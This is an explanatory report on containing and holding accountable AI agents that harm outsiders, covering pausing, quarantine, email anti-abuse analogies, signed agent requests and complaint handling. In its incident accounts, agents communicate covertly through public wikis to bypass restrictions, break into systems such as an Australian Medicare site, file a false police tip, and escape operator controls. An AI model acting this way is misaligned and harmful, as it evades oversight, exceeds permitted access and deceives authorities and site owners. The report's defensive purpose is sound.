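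The operator should search for related agents, meaning any that share the paused agent's instructions, model version, environment, credentials or files, and any that it started. It is safest to pause them all and release each one after checking it. Stopping one agent on OpenAI's message board would have left more than a thousand others, whereas AISI ended every run of its exercise.

A person, not the agent, should undo outside effects. The operator can delete a package from its own account, withdraw a false report or cancel an order. The operator should not go back into a victim's system to repair the damage, because that would be another intrusion. If the agent edited someone else's website, the operator should ask the owner what would help before making more edits.

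Before restarting, the operator can rerun the task many times from the point where the trouble began, in an isolated copy of the environment. If the agent still does the harmful thing in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If agents caused an incident in 10% of runs, 30 clean runs in a row would happen only 4% of the time, so they are good evidence that the rate is below 10%. Similar evidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean runs. Even at 1%, a fleet of 1,200 agents would cause about 12 incidents if each ran the task once. The result also depends on the agents behaving in the copy as they would on the real internet. After the test, the operator should restart a few agents under low caps and close monitoring, then add more gradually.

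The quarantine studies suggest that the team running an agent could check it and approve a restart after a first minor alarm, but that someone outside the team should decide after repeated or serious alarms. The agent should never be able to lift the restriction itself.

### When a provider or host suspends a customer

An operator can carry out all six steps on its own agents, but a model provider or cloud host can do only some of them and needs the customer for the rest.

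| Step | Operator | Model provider | Cloud host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops the agent and its connections | Stops answering the agent's requests | Disconnects the machine |
| Revoke access | Revokes all keys it gave the agent | Revokes the key to the model | Revokes keys to the cloud account |
| Save evidence | Transcript, logs and machine | Prompts and answers | Traffic records and a copy of the disk |
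| Find related agents | Searches its whole fleet | Searches the account, and other accounts for similar instructions | Checks the customer's other machines |
| Undo effects | Contacts those affected and makes repairs | Tells the customer what it found | Removes harmful content from its own machines |
| Test and restart | Reruns the task | Asks what the customer changed, then watches the account | Does the same, using traffic data |

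A model provider can't stop a script already running on the customer's machine. A host can, but the agent's software may start again elsewhere. In a serious case, the two should therefore act at about the same time, although neither may know who the other is until the customer or a victim tells them.

The notice needs to reach a person. If it goes to an inbox that the agent manages, the agent could archive, answer or delete it. Livingood and colleagues recommend that providers agree with customers at sign-up on how to contact them. A model provider could ask for a phone number and an address that no agent can use. The notice should give the time, the key involved and the evidence, because a customer with hundreds of agents otherwise has to guess which one caused the alarm.

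A provider can start with a narrow restriction, such as suspending one key or refusing tool calls while still answering ordinary questions. This is similar to a leaky walled garden and suits cases where the evidence is weak. If the agent is breaking into other systems, the provider should cut it off entirely. If the customer does nothing, the provider can tighten the restrictions and eventually close the account. Even then, the customer may move to another provider or run a downloaded model.

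### The cost of stopping legitimate work

Quarantine can harm the customers it interrupts. In the 2018 study, about 10% of customers complained about the disruption and 3% threatened to cancel their contracts. Some ran small businesses on a home connection, including a medical clinic and shops whose payment terminals stopped working. Çetin and colleagues think that fear of losing customers may be enough to keep providers from using quarantine. Model providers and cloud hosts have the same reason to hesitate before quarantining a customer that pays them well.

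Whether to pause an agent depends on how likely the alarm is to be true. Let C be the cost of a needless pause and H the harm that a justified pause prevents. Pausing is worthwhile when

probability that the alarm is true > C ÷ (C + H)

If an hour's pause costs $50 and would prevent $5,000 of harm, the threshold is about 1%. In the previous section's example, 0.9% of the first monitor's alerts were true, which is just below the threshold. After a second check, about 14% were true, which is well above it. If the pause costs $20,000, perhaps because the agent handles a company's payments, the threshold rises to 80% and neither monitor is good enough.

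In that case the operator can hold only the actions that affect outsiders, or have an employee take over the urgent work. It should prepare for this, as the European provider did when it kept online banking available in quarantine. The operator should set its thresholds in advance and include strangers' losses in H, because an employee deciding on a busy day will immediately see the disruption from the pause but may never hear about the harm to strangers.

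A pause can also hurt outsiders if it leaves an order or a change to shared records half finished. The software should stop between tool calls when it can, and show an employee what remains. If an agent is attacking someone, stopping it immediately is more important than avoiding unfinished work.

A quarantine caused by a false alarm should be quick to lift. In a few of the 2018 cases, a technician visited a customer's home, found no infection and referred the customer back to the provider's staff, which prolonged the quarantine. Some customers also wanted to reach those staff in the evening or at the weekend. An operator whose agents work all night needs someone on call who can examine an alarm and release an agent, or should accept that a false alarm at midnight will stop the agent's work until morning.

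### Why a restart is not a repair

Removing a bot from a computer removes the cause of the harm, but an agent that breaks into a stranger's system may have no malware to remove. The operator can wipe the agent's machine and restart it, but the same model with the same instructions may do the same thing, as Anthropic's research model did in most reruns of its intrusion. Similarly, restarting a camera infected with Mirai clears the malware, but the camera can be reinfected if its password isn't changed.

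The operator therefore has to change something that contributed to the harm. It can correct an impossible task, close a connection, remove a permission, add a clear prohibition or use another model. The same change may not work for every model, since Mythos 5 was harder to deter than Opus 4.7. Retraining might change a model's tendencies, but is usually up to the model provider and takes far longer than a pause. Until then, the operator has to rely on restrictions around the agent.

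An agent can also continue an earlier agent's work, as AISI's agents did using accounts and instructions that were still online. Wiping the first agent's machine would not have removed either. Before a restart, the operator should search for such accounts, messages and files, delete what it can, and ask the sites hosting them to remove the rest.

A period without incidents after the restart is weak evidence that the fix worked. In the Mirai trial, 74% of customers who received no notice were clean after two weeks, so a provider that looked only at its quarantined customers would have greatly overestimated the effect of quarantine. Agents may likewise cause no harm for weeks because they never meet the obstacle that led to the original harm. The operator should count how often restarted agents meet a similar obstacle and how often they then stop or ask for help.

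## How spam senders were made accountable

Internet providers had little reason to quarantine paying customers for the benefit of strangers. Other networks gave them one by refusing mail from networks that let spam out. Mail services later added ways to verify a message's sender and began penalizing senders whose messages drew too many complaints. Websites that receive agents' requests have only begun to develop similar measures.

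### Blocklists and port 25

A mail server can check a blocklist while a sender is still connecting. If the connection comes from 192.0.2.25, the server reverses the order of the four numbers, adds the list's domain and looks up a name such as 25.2.0.192.list.example. If the lookup returns an answer, the address is on the list, and the server can refuse the message before storing or filtering it.

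Some lists contain the IP addresses of infected machines. The anti-spam organization Spamhaus publishes a Policy Blocklist of IP addresses, mostly home connections, that shouldn't deliver mail directly to other companies' servers, whether or not they have sent spam. Other lists contain domains, so a server can catch a message that links to a spammer's website even if it comes from an IP address that isn't on any list.

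List operators gather evidence from spam traps, filters and recipients' reports. How an address gets off a list depends on why it was listed. An infected machine's address may drop off automatically once the spam stops, or the machine's owner may be able to remove it with an online form, but it will return if the spam resumes. For a deliberate spammer, the list operator may deal only with the internet provider and want evidence that the customer is gone. A listing can also cover the provider's own mail servers. One provider that van Eeten and Bauer interviewed spent millions on monitoring after this happened to it.

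Providers can also stop much of the spam before it leaves their networks by blocking home customers' outgoing connections to port 25, which mail servers use to accept messages from one another. A bot needs that port to deliver spam straight to recipients' servers, but a home computer rarely does, because its mail program logs in to a mail service on a different port. The few customers who run their own mail servers can ask for an exception. A bot may still send spam through the provider's mail server with the customer's password, but the provider can then count the messages and identify the account.

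Port blocking hides infected machines from spam traps without cleaning them, so spam counts can't measure how much it helps against botnets. Recipients get less spam, but the machines can still be used in flooding attacks or to steal passwords.

### Checking who sent a message

Anyone can write any address in an email's "From" line. Three standards help a mail service detect forgeries. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner list the IP addresses that may send its mail. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) lets the owner sign the domain's messages. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) compares the domains that passed those checks with the domain in the "From" line.

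Suppose shop.example sends a receipt through a mail service, mailer.example. A forger who owns cheap.example sends a fake receipt that also shows shop.example as the sender. Each message also has a return address, which readers normally don't see, for delivery failure notices.

| Check | Genuine receipt | Forged receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Visible sender | orders@shop.example | orders@shop.example |
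| SPF: may this IP address send mail for the return address's domain? | Yes, for mailer.example | Yes, for cheap.example |
| DKIM: does the signature match a key that the signing domain published? | Yes, for shop.example | Yes, for cheap.example |
| DMARC: does the visible domain match one that passed SPF or DKIM? | Yes, through DKIM | No |

The forged message passes the first two checks, but for the wrong domain. The mail service then looks up shop.example's published policy for such failures, which may be to do nothing, send the message to the spam folder or reject it.

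The forger could instead register shop-receipts.example and pass all three checks. Authentication alone therefore can't identify spam, but it lets mail services tie a record of past behavior to a domain name. A domain is a better basis for that record than an IP address, which many senders may share.

### Complaint thresholds

When someone clicks "report spam", the mail service counts a complaint against the sender. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* sets limits for bulk senders, which send about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google adds up all mail from the same main domain, so a company can't stay below this volume by spreading its messages across subdomains. A sender that reaches it once is a bulk sender permanently.

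Amazon applies similar limits to customers of its Simple Email Service (SES), which sends mail for other companies. AWS's *Reputation metrics messages* gives the thresholds, which also cover hard bounces (messages to addresses that don't exist).

| | Gmail | Amazon SES |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended complaint rate | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Effect of a higher rate | Fewer messages reach the inbox | Automatic review of the account |
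| Serious complaint rate | Above 0.3%, Google won't help with delivery problems | From 0.5%, Amazon may stop the account from sending |
| Bounce rate | No published threshold in the FAQ | Review from 5%, possible stop from 10% |
| Period | One day | Enough mail to represent the sender's usual practice |

For a company that sends 5,000 messages a day, a complaint rate of 0.1% is only five complaints a day, and 0.3% is 15. Gmail also requires bulk senders to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and since November 2025 it has rejected more of the mail that breaks its rules.

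Amazon SES customers share IP addresses, so AWS warns that it may pause one customer's sending to protect the reputation of addresses that others use. A customer under review can usually keep sending. According to AWS's *Amazon SES Sending review process FAQs*, an appeal has to explain the cause and list changes the customer has already made, rather than changes it plans to make. If Amazon accepts that the changes will work, it counts only later complaints. It may immediately pause sending for a customer with repeated problems.

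The bounce limit could have caught AI Village's agents, which sent about 300 emails to charities and journalists, mostly to addresses they had made up. If they had used Amazon SES, their bounce rate would probably have been above 50%, and Amazon may stop an account at 10%. The complaint rate would have been less useful, since a single complaint among 300 messages is already 0.33%. Gmail's limits for bulk senders wouldn't have applied to so little mail.

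### What happened when McColo went offline

McColo was a Californian company that hosted servers, and some of its customers used them to control botnets. Complaints had little effect, as Clayton (2009) recounts in *How much did shutting down McColo help?* Then the Washington Post showed the results of an investigation to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and they cut it off on November 11, 2008.

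Six major botnets lost contact with their controllers, and spam fell immediately. Spamhaus saw about 60% fewer attempts to deliver spam, and the security company Marshal8e6 measured a 70% fall, according to eWeek's *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover*. Other reported falls ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thinks the low figures came from services that measured spam only after blocklists had removed much of it.

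Clayton's data from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers fit that explanation. Mail that a blocklist stopped fell by a larger proportion than spam overall. Messages that the provider rejected because the recipient didn't exist fell from as many as 900,000 a day to about 50,000. Legitimate mail stayed fairly steady, so the fall wasn't just part of a general drop in email. The bots started sending spam again when another network reconnected McColo for a few hours, which is good evidence that the disconnection caused the fall.

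The drop in spam after the McColo shutdown lasted only months. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that spam had returned to its earlier volume, and by July 2009 Clayton was describing the reduction as temporary. The shutdown removed the botnets' controllers but left the infected machines in place, and spammers could look for another host. A careless operator that loses its model provider can likewise switch to another.

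### The costs of holding senders responsible

When senders share an IP address, blocklists and reputation scores also penalize those who sent no spam. Google's *Email sender guidelines* warns that any sender on a shared address affects the reputation of everyone who uses it. A small business may therefore lose mail because of another customer of its mail service. It can complain to the service or move to another one, which puts pressure on a company that can act. In the meantime, the business is still harmed.

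Recovery can also be slow. A bulk sender that exceeds Gmail's 0.3% limit has to stay below it for seven consecutive days before it can get help with delivery problems. In the meantime, its customers may be left waiting for receipts or password resets.

The organizations that make these decisions answer to few outsiders. Amazon acts on reports from anti-spam organizations but doesn't tell the affected customer which organization reported them or which messages caused the problem. This secrecy makes it harder for spammers to evade the tests, but also makes a mistaken report hard to challenge.

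A few large mail companies hold much of the power. Google writes the rules for mail to Gmail, measures the complaints and decides on requests for help. A sender can't avoid Google by switching providers, because its recipients chose Gmail. This arrangement has made spam more expensive to send, but a similar one for agents would probably have the same problems.

### How an agent's request can carry a signature

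The table gives possible equivalents for agents.

| Email measure | Possible equivalent for agents | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Port 25 blocking | The operator lets agents send mail and submit data only through its own servers | A way for outsiders to verify it |
| SPF and DKIM | Signed requests | Wider use |
| DMARC policy | The operator announces that all its agents sign, so sites can refuse unsigned requests from its addresses | A reliable list of those addresses |
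| Complaint thresholds | Model providers and hosts review operators that draw complaints | A common way to count complaints |
| Blocklists | Sites share lists of operators with bad records | A trusted organization to run them |

Signed requests are the furthest along. Without them, a website has to judge an agent mainly by its IP address and its user-agent string, which is the name a program gives itself. Any program can copy another's name, and cloud customers share and exchange addresses. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a method known as Web Bot Auth. Suppose an agent run by operator.example wants to file a ticket at tickets.example.com:

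1. The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one at a fixed web address on operator.example.
2. The operator's software signs the request with the private key. The signature covers at least the name of the ticket site and a pointer to the public key, and includes creation and expiry times.
3. The ticket site fetches the public key from operator.example and keeps a copy for later requests.
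4. The site checks the signature and the expiry time. If both are valid, it can record the request under the operator's key address, and can limit or block that address.

The operator's forward proxy is a good place to sign the agent's outgoing traffic, because the agent then never holds the private key and can't leave the signature out. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to sign it.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed the parts it covers. Meunier and Major stress that it doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether it has permission for the request. In the minimal version, the signature doesn't cover the page address or the message, so anyone who obtains it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, while Cloudflare, which handles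 traffic for many websites, suggests about a minute.

For a ticket or a police tip, the operator should also sign the method, the path and a digest (a short fingerprint) of the message. The recipient can later show exactly which message the operator's key signed, which would be strong evidence in a dispute over a false report.

If someone steals the private key, the operator's fastest way to revoke it is to remove the matching public key from its website. Sites with a stored copy of the public key may keep accepting the thief's signatures until they refresh it. Meunier and Major's example allows sites to keep a copy for a day.

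### Who signs in late 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, formed a Web Bot Auth group in October 2025. According to IETF's *WG Action* (2025), the group planned to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026. The group didn't adopt Meunier and Major's document, which is still a draft, until September 1, 2026.

Companies began using the method before that. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests and that Google signs some of its agent's requests as an experiment. Google still advises websites to rely mainly on IP addresses and related checks. Meta started signing some requests from its Muse agent around October 12 but was still signing few of them at the end of the month (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*).

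These signatures often identify the company that provides the agent instead of the customer who uses it. Amazon's agent service, for example, signs browser traffic with one key for the whole service, though it plans separate keys for customers. A site that blocks the shared key blocks every customer, which repeats the problem of innocent neighbors. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes Cloudflare's partial remedy, a scrambled user ID that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent without learning the person's name.

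### Identifying one agent among many

An operator with 1,200 agents also needs to know which one caused a complaint. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues propose identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session. People who deal with the instance could look up information about it, for example its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions. An operator could apply the idea as follows:

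1. Give each agent run a random ID, and store the ID with the transcript.
2. Publish general information about the agent, including its purpose and a contact address.
3. Include the ID in each request, and have the proxy sign it.
4. Ask recipients to quote the ID in any complaint.
5. Use the ID to find the transcript and stop the right agent.

Meunier and Major's method already allows extra signed information of this kind. A separate IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), proposes a standard format for publishing an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. The Philadelphia police could have quoted a run ID from the false tip without working out whose agent had sent it. A new ID for each run also makes it harder for sites to track a person across tasks.

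### Whether operators could have reputation scores

The IETF group's charter excludes assigning reputations to bots, so websites or outside companies would have to do it. A site could easily keep its own record of operators that ignore its rate limits or submit false forms. A score shared among many sites would be more powerful but much harder to get right.

Complaint rates work in email because a large mail service has records of both the messages and the "report spam" clicks. A typical website has records of only its own visitors, and there is no common button for reporting an agent. Companies such as Cloudflare could combine records from many sites, but they would then have the kind of power that Google has over email.

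Complaint thresholds for agents would also have to account for severity. At a million requests a day, a 0.1% limit would allow 1,000 harmful requests. That may be acceptable for slightly excessive page loads but not for break-ins. A sensible score would use rates for minor nuisances and count each confirmed intrusion as grounds for review.

An operator can take a long time to build a clean record. If complaints are independent, a site has to see about 3,000 requests without a complaint to be 95% confident that the operator's true complaint rate is below 0.1%. A large operator makes that many requests in minutes, while a small one may not make them in months. Reaching the same confidence that harm is rarer than one intrusion in 23,500 runs, the rate in Anthropic's first search, would take about 70,000 clean runs. Even then the record might be misleading, because victims who don't notice an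 intrusion won't complain about it. Neither of the organizations that Anthropic reached before its July report had noticed the intrusion.

Meunier and Major acknowledge that an operator with a bad record can also abandon its web address and start again under a new one. Mail services face the same problem with new domains, and Gmail applies its rules to new bulk senders on a faster timetable. Websites could give unknown operators low limits and raise them gradually, but this would favor established companies.

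At the group's meeting in November 2025, Alissa Cooper questioned whether a bot's identity was a good proxy for its behavior (IETF, 2025). John Levine compared the problem to email, where reputation had taken three decades to develop and still wasn't perfect, and advised the group to study the bad ideas too. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, makes a similar point to Cooper's, that knowing who is asking doesn't settle whether to let them in. A good record still helps in deciding how many requests to allow or which to check first. But agents from even the best-known laboratories broke into other companies in 2026, so a good record shouldn't replace checks on what an agent is doing.

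### Keeping anonymity possible

Some bots that visit websites are anonymous for good reason. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a Consumer Reports bot that checks the prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot had to identify itself, a shop could show it different prices or block it.

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a way to limit bots without identifying them:

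1. An organization called an anchor vets the bot's operator, for example by confirming that it is a registered company, and issues an endorsement.
2. The bot uses a zero-knowledge proof to show the site that it has a valid endorsement and hasn't already used it there in the current period. The proof reveals nothing else about the bot.
3. The site issues a credential that allows a set number of requests.
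4. The bot uses the credential without revealing which of the anchor's customers it is.

This would help with overload but be little use after a false tip or a break-in. Rescorla and Barnes accept that a site couldn't block a particular bot, audit its behavior or build a record on it. They also warn that if registration is cheap, one bot can collect several credentials. An operator that registered 1,200 agents separately would get 1,200 allowances, which brings back the problem with separate rate limits.

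The proposal only partly solves the Consumer Reports problem. The shop wouldn't know whose bot was visiting, but it might still recognize it as a bot and show all bots different prices. A reasonable compromise would be to let agents read public pages anonymously within modest limits and require a signature when they submit something. The IETF (2026) group still had both proposals on its meeting agenda in July 2026, with 40 minutes for each.

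### Small operators and agents that don't sign

Gillmor also worried that signatures would mainly create a fast lane for companies with plenty of resources. Signing needn't be expensive, though. A small operator needs a domain, a key and some software, which is much easier than buying its own block of IP addresses. It also doesn't need to make an arrangement with each website. Meunier and Major also say that a missing signature is not evidence against a visitor.

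But websites can ignore that advice. Cloudflare already requires operators to register their keys before it counts their traffic as verified, and a site could refuse all other agent traffic. A fairer rule would follow Gmail, which applies its strictest requirements only to high-volume senders. Websites could let unsigned agents in at a low rate and require signatures only above that rate.

The largest gap is that some agents never sign their requests. Meunier and Major designed their method for honest clients that want sites to recognize them. An agent that escapes its operator's controls also bypasses the proxy that signs its requests, so much of the harmful traffic in the 2026 intrusions would probably have been unsigned. If an agent uses a stolen password, the site's records point to the password's owner. Signatures would have been more useful when agents acted through their normal tools,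 as with the false police tip.

Other agents work inside a person's own browser and may look like an ordinary logged-in customer to a website. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) recommends limiting important actions no matter who seems to be performing them. A site can cap spending, ask the account holder to confirm anything unusual, issue a receipt and provide a way to undo the action. These measures also help against stolen passwords, especially if the confirmation goes to a device that the agent can't use. However, the website has to pay for them instead of the agent's operator.

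## Receiving complaints and warning those harmed

A website owner whose defenses fail can still complain to whoever runs the agent. A complaint can stop harm that only the person harmed has noticed, but it often has to pass through several organizations before it reaches someone who can stop the agent.

### Finding someone to complain to

Suppose a volunteer who runs a small gardening wiki finds 900 unwanted edits from the IP address 198.51.100.14. The server's log records the time of each edit and the name the visitor's software used, which could be false.

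The volunteer can look up the address for free in the public records of the five regional registries that allocate the world's IP addresses. These records list the organization that holds each range, usually with an abuse contact. For an agent, that organization is often a cloud host. On DseWiki, the programming wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board, 98.5% of the suspected agent edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. A moderator looking up those addresses would have found Microsoft's contact details instead of OpenAI's.

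If the record has no contact, the volunteer can try abuse@ followed by the organization's domain. *Mailbox Names for Common Services, Roles and Functions* (Crocker, 1997), an internet standard also known as RFC 2142, reserves that name for complaints about bad behavior. The name is only a convention, so the message may bounce or reach a mailbox that nobody reads.

The complaint should include the source address, the time and time zone of each edit, the pages affected and the relevant log lines. It should also give the source port, a number that helps distinguish machines sharing one address. The host can then work out which customer was using the address and either forward the complaint or disconnect the machine. If it forwards the complaint, the operator still has to find the agent responsible.

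Suppose the volunteer finds a working contact 90% of the time, the host forwards half of the complaints it gets, and the operator acts on half of those. The chance that the complaint stops the agent is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 22.5%

These numbers are invented, but they show why it helps if outsiders can reach the operator directly. If the volunteer could do that just as reliably, the chance would double to 45%.

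### What registries and registrars have to do

The RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, requires networks to list an abuse contact and checks at least once a year that the address works. The check is largely automatic, so an unread mailbox can pass. A 2019 proposal to require someone to confirm that they monitor the mailbox failed to win enough support. ARIN, which covers the United States, Canada and parts of the Caribbean, emails the listed contacts every year and gives them 60 days to confirm their details, but a confirmation doesn't show that anyone answers complaints.

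Operators of large networks receive too many complaints to read each one. *An Extensible Format for Email Feedback Reports* (RFC 5965; Shafranovich, Levine and Kucherawy, 2010) describes a format that lets software sort them. A report has three parts: an explanation for people, a list of labeled fields such as the source address and the type of abuse, and the offending email or its headers. This works for complaints about an agent's spam, but not for complaints about its wiki edits, which have no email to attach. A later format, XARF, covers other kinds of abuse, including attacks on login pages.

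Many companies also publish a file called security.txt at a fixed place on their websites. *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure* (RFC 9116; Foudil and Shafranovich, 2022) requires the file to include a contact and an expiry date. The file is meant for people who have found a flaw in the company's own systems. Someone with a complaint about the company's agents may find a contact there, but that person may have no power over the agents.

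The strongest duties apply to registrars, the companies that sell domain names. Since April 2024, their contracts with ICANN, the organization that coordinates the domain name system, have required them to confirm receipt of abuse reports. If they have actionable evidence that a customer is using a domain for malware, botnets, phishing or pharming (secretly redirecting visitors to a fake site), they must promptly act to stop or disrupt it. This duty covers spam only when it is used to deliver one of those four. An agent that floods a wiki or files a false report usually does it from an IP address without using a domain of its own, in which case no registrar has a duty to act.

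### Whether notices work

*Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* (Jhaveri, Çetin and colleagues, 2017), a survey of the research, describes a reporting system that depends mostly on voluntary work. Some people collect evidence of abuse, others pass it on, and the owner of the affected machine or website decides whether to act. It recommends more experiments on which features of a notice lead to action.

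Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, ran an experiment on websites that were spreading malware and that people had reported to StopBadware, an anti-malware organization. Some sites got a detailed notice, some a minimal one and some none.

| | Detailed notice | No notice |
|---|---|---|
| Clean after one day | 32% | 13% |
| Clean after 16 days | 62% | 45% |

The detailed notice led to the cleanup of about 31% (17 of every 55) of the sites that would otherwise still have been infected after 16 days. Minimal notices worked about as well as sending nothing. A further notice from another sender didn't help either.

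Other studies support the value of detail. Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, notified thousands of network operators about security problems, varying the recipient and wording. Notices worked best when they included the details and went directly to the contacts in the registry records rather than through national cyber response teams. Most contacts still did nothing, and reminders didn't help. Çetin, Jhaveri and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Role of Sender Reputation in Abuse Reporting and Cleanup*, sent notices about hacked websites from an individual, a university and an anti-malware organization. Detailed notices increased cleanup, but they found no evidence that the sender's reputation mattered, which is encouraging for people a large company doesn't know, such as a wiki moderator.

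The largest effects come from a study without random assignment. *Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016) followed 760,935 website hijackings. When Google could contact the owner directly, cleanup was over 50% more likely and infections were at least 62% shorter. But owners who give Google a way to reach them are probably more attentive anyway. Over 12% of the sites suffered a new attack within 30 days, often because the owner had removed the symptoms without fixing the cause.

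Owners of hacked websites have their own reason to act on a notice, because browsers may warn visitors away from their sites. The networks that received notices about forged source addresses had much less to gain, and the notices in that trial made no significant difference overall. An agent's operator similarly has little to gain from acting on a notice, though pausing an agent takes far less work than reconfiguring a network.

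### What happened to the owners of the affected wikis

DseWiki's moderator noticed the strange edits on June 2, according to the timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). If a complaint that day had led OpenAI to stop the agents within two weeks, it would have prevented nearly nine in ten of their edits, because most came in the week starting June 16.

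Nobody has reported such a complaint. Satter and Seetharaman write in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that they tried to contact the owners of several other affected sites, including the chemistry wiki, but got no replies. The University of Toronto told them it was looking into the agents' apparent use of its link shortener.

Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis. He told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him, although the researchers had published their findings five days earlier. DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up. OpenAI did not directly answer when Reuters asked whether it was contacting site owners.

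OpenAI may have known much earlier. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki that the researchers linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that employees had seen the edits and shut the agents down. If so, the company had weeks to write to Leitner.

When Wikipedia's volunteer editors asked an agent called TomWikiAssist whether its owner had instructed it to edit, it replied that this was "not a policy question", according to Gizmodo. One editor then posted text meant to stop any agent running on Claude. It didn't work, and the agent complained about it on its blog. Outsiders shouldn't need to negotiate with an agent or try to disable it, and neither is a dependable way to reach its owner.

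The Wikimedia Foundation, unlike most of the smaller sites, had the resources to investigate for itself. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that its investigation found OpenAI's agents had tried to edit Wikipedia and to misuse a note-taking tool that the foundation hosts. The foundation published the attempted edits for others to examine.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

The Philadelphia police didn't complain about the false homicide tip because they didn't know about it. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website that collects tips about open cases. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes part of the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left the name and contact fields blank.

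The website's records show that the tip was marked as spam and never forwarded to police, according to Fortune. This was lucky, because a detective who received it could have lost time looking for a witness who didn't exist, and would have had no way to reply and check.

According to a White House statement quoted by IANS, Anthropic discovered incidents involving government and other systems in late September. These presumably include the tip. Anthropic told the police on October 7 and said that it would publish a report two days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police searched their records and found the tip only after Anthropic told them. So Anthropic took about two months to find the tip and probably another one or two weeks to tell the police.

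The police objected to the tip and complained that Anthropic hadn't told them about it for months (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*). In their statement, they said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

Anthropic could have shortened this delay by checking submitted forms sooner and telling recipients as soon as it found a false one. A better complaints desk would not have shortened it, because nobody outside the company had anything to complain about.

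### A late warning to the Australian government

An operator can also discover the harm and send a warning that fails to reach the right people. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance program. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what happened next.

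| Date | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | The agent enters the website | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the intrusion by this date | 55 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 84 |
| September 11 | Agency staff see the email | 85 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 89 |
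| September 22 | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details | 96 |

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office and several national security bodies learned of the incident nine days after the email.

The wording probably didn't help. OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" that its model had identified, although it also explained that the model had used the flaw to read internal files. The agency's security chief then told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability", and staff spent the next day checking that it was real. An opening sentence such as "Our AI agent entered your server without permission on June 18" would have made it clearer that the agency had an intrusion to investigate as well as a flaw to fix.

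OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, deleted data or kept a way back in. The agency still needed to know quickly, because others could have found and used the same flaw. OpenAI had intended to wait until it could give agencies a detailed account, but now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

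The agency was also slow, taking a week to contact OpenAI after confirming the flaw, even though OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Operators have no control over their victims' procedures, but they can phone when an email goes unanswered.

### What an abuse contact for agents needs

The operator should publish its abuse contact wherever a stranger is likely to look, including its website, its security.txt file and the user-agent string its agents send to websites. The abuse@ address at its main domain should also work. If the operator rents machines, people who look up the IP address will find the hosting company, so the operator should arrange for that company to forward complaints immediately.

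Staff then have to match the complaint to an agent's run. A signed run ID makes this easy, but many complaints won't include one. The complaint form should ask for the source address and port, the time with its time zone, the affected page and a copy of any message. Staff can then search the proxy log for every run that contacted the site around that time. If 40 runs did, the port or the text of the message may identify the right one. Complaints may arrive months later, which is another reason to keep a record of outside contacts for a year.

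Whoever handles the complaint needs the authority to pause the agent and any related agents without asking the team that runs them, much as AISI's staff could stop their whole exercise within an hour. Only someone outside that team should be able to reverse the pause.

Deadlines should depend mainly on whether the harm is still going on. The following are suggestions.

| Complaint | First action | Deadline |
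|---|---|---|
| An agent is still attacking, flooding or editing a site | Pause the agent and any related ones | 1 hour, day or night |
| An agent sent a false report to police or another authority | Telephone the authority and withdraw the report | 4 hours |
| The harm has stopped but someone has to repair it | Explain what happened and offer help | 1 working day |
| An agent sent a few unwanted requests or messages | Block further contact and reply | 3 working days |

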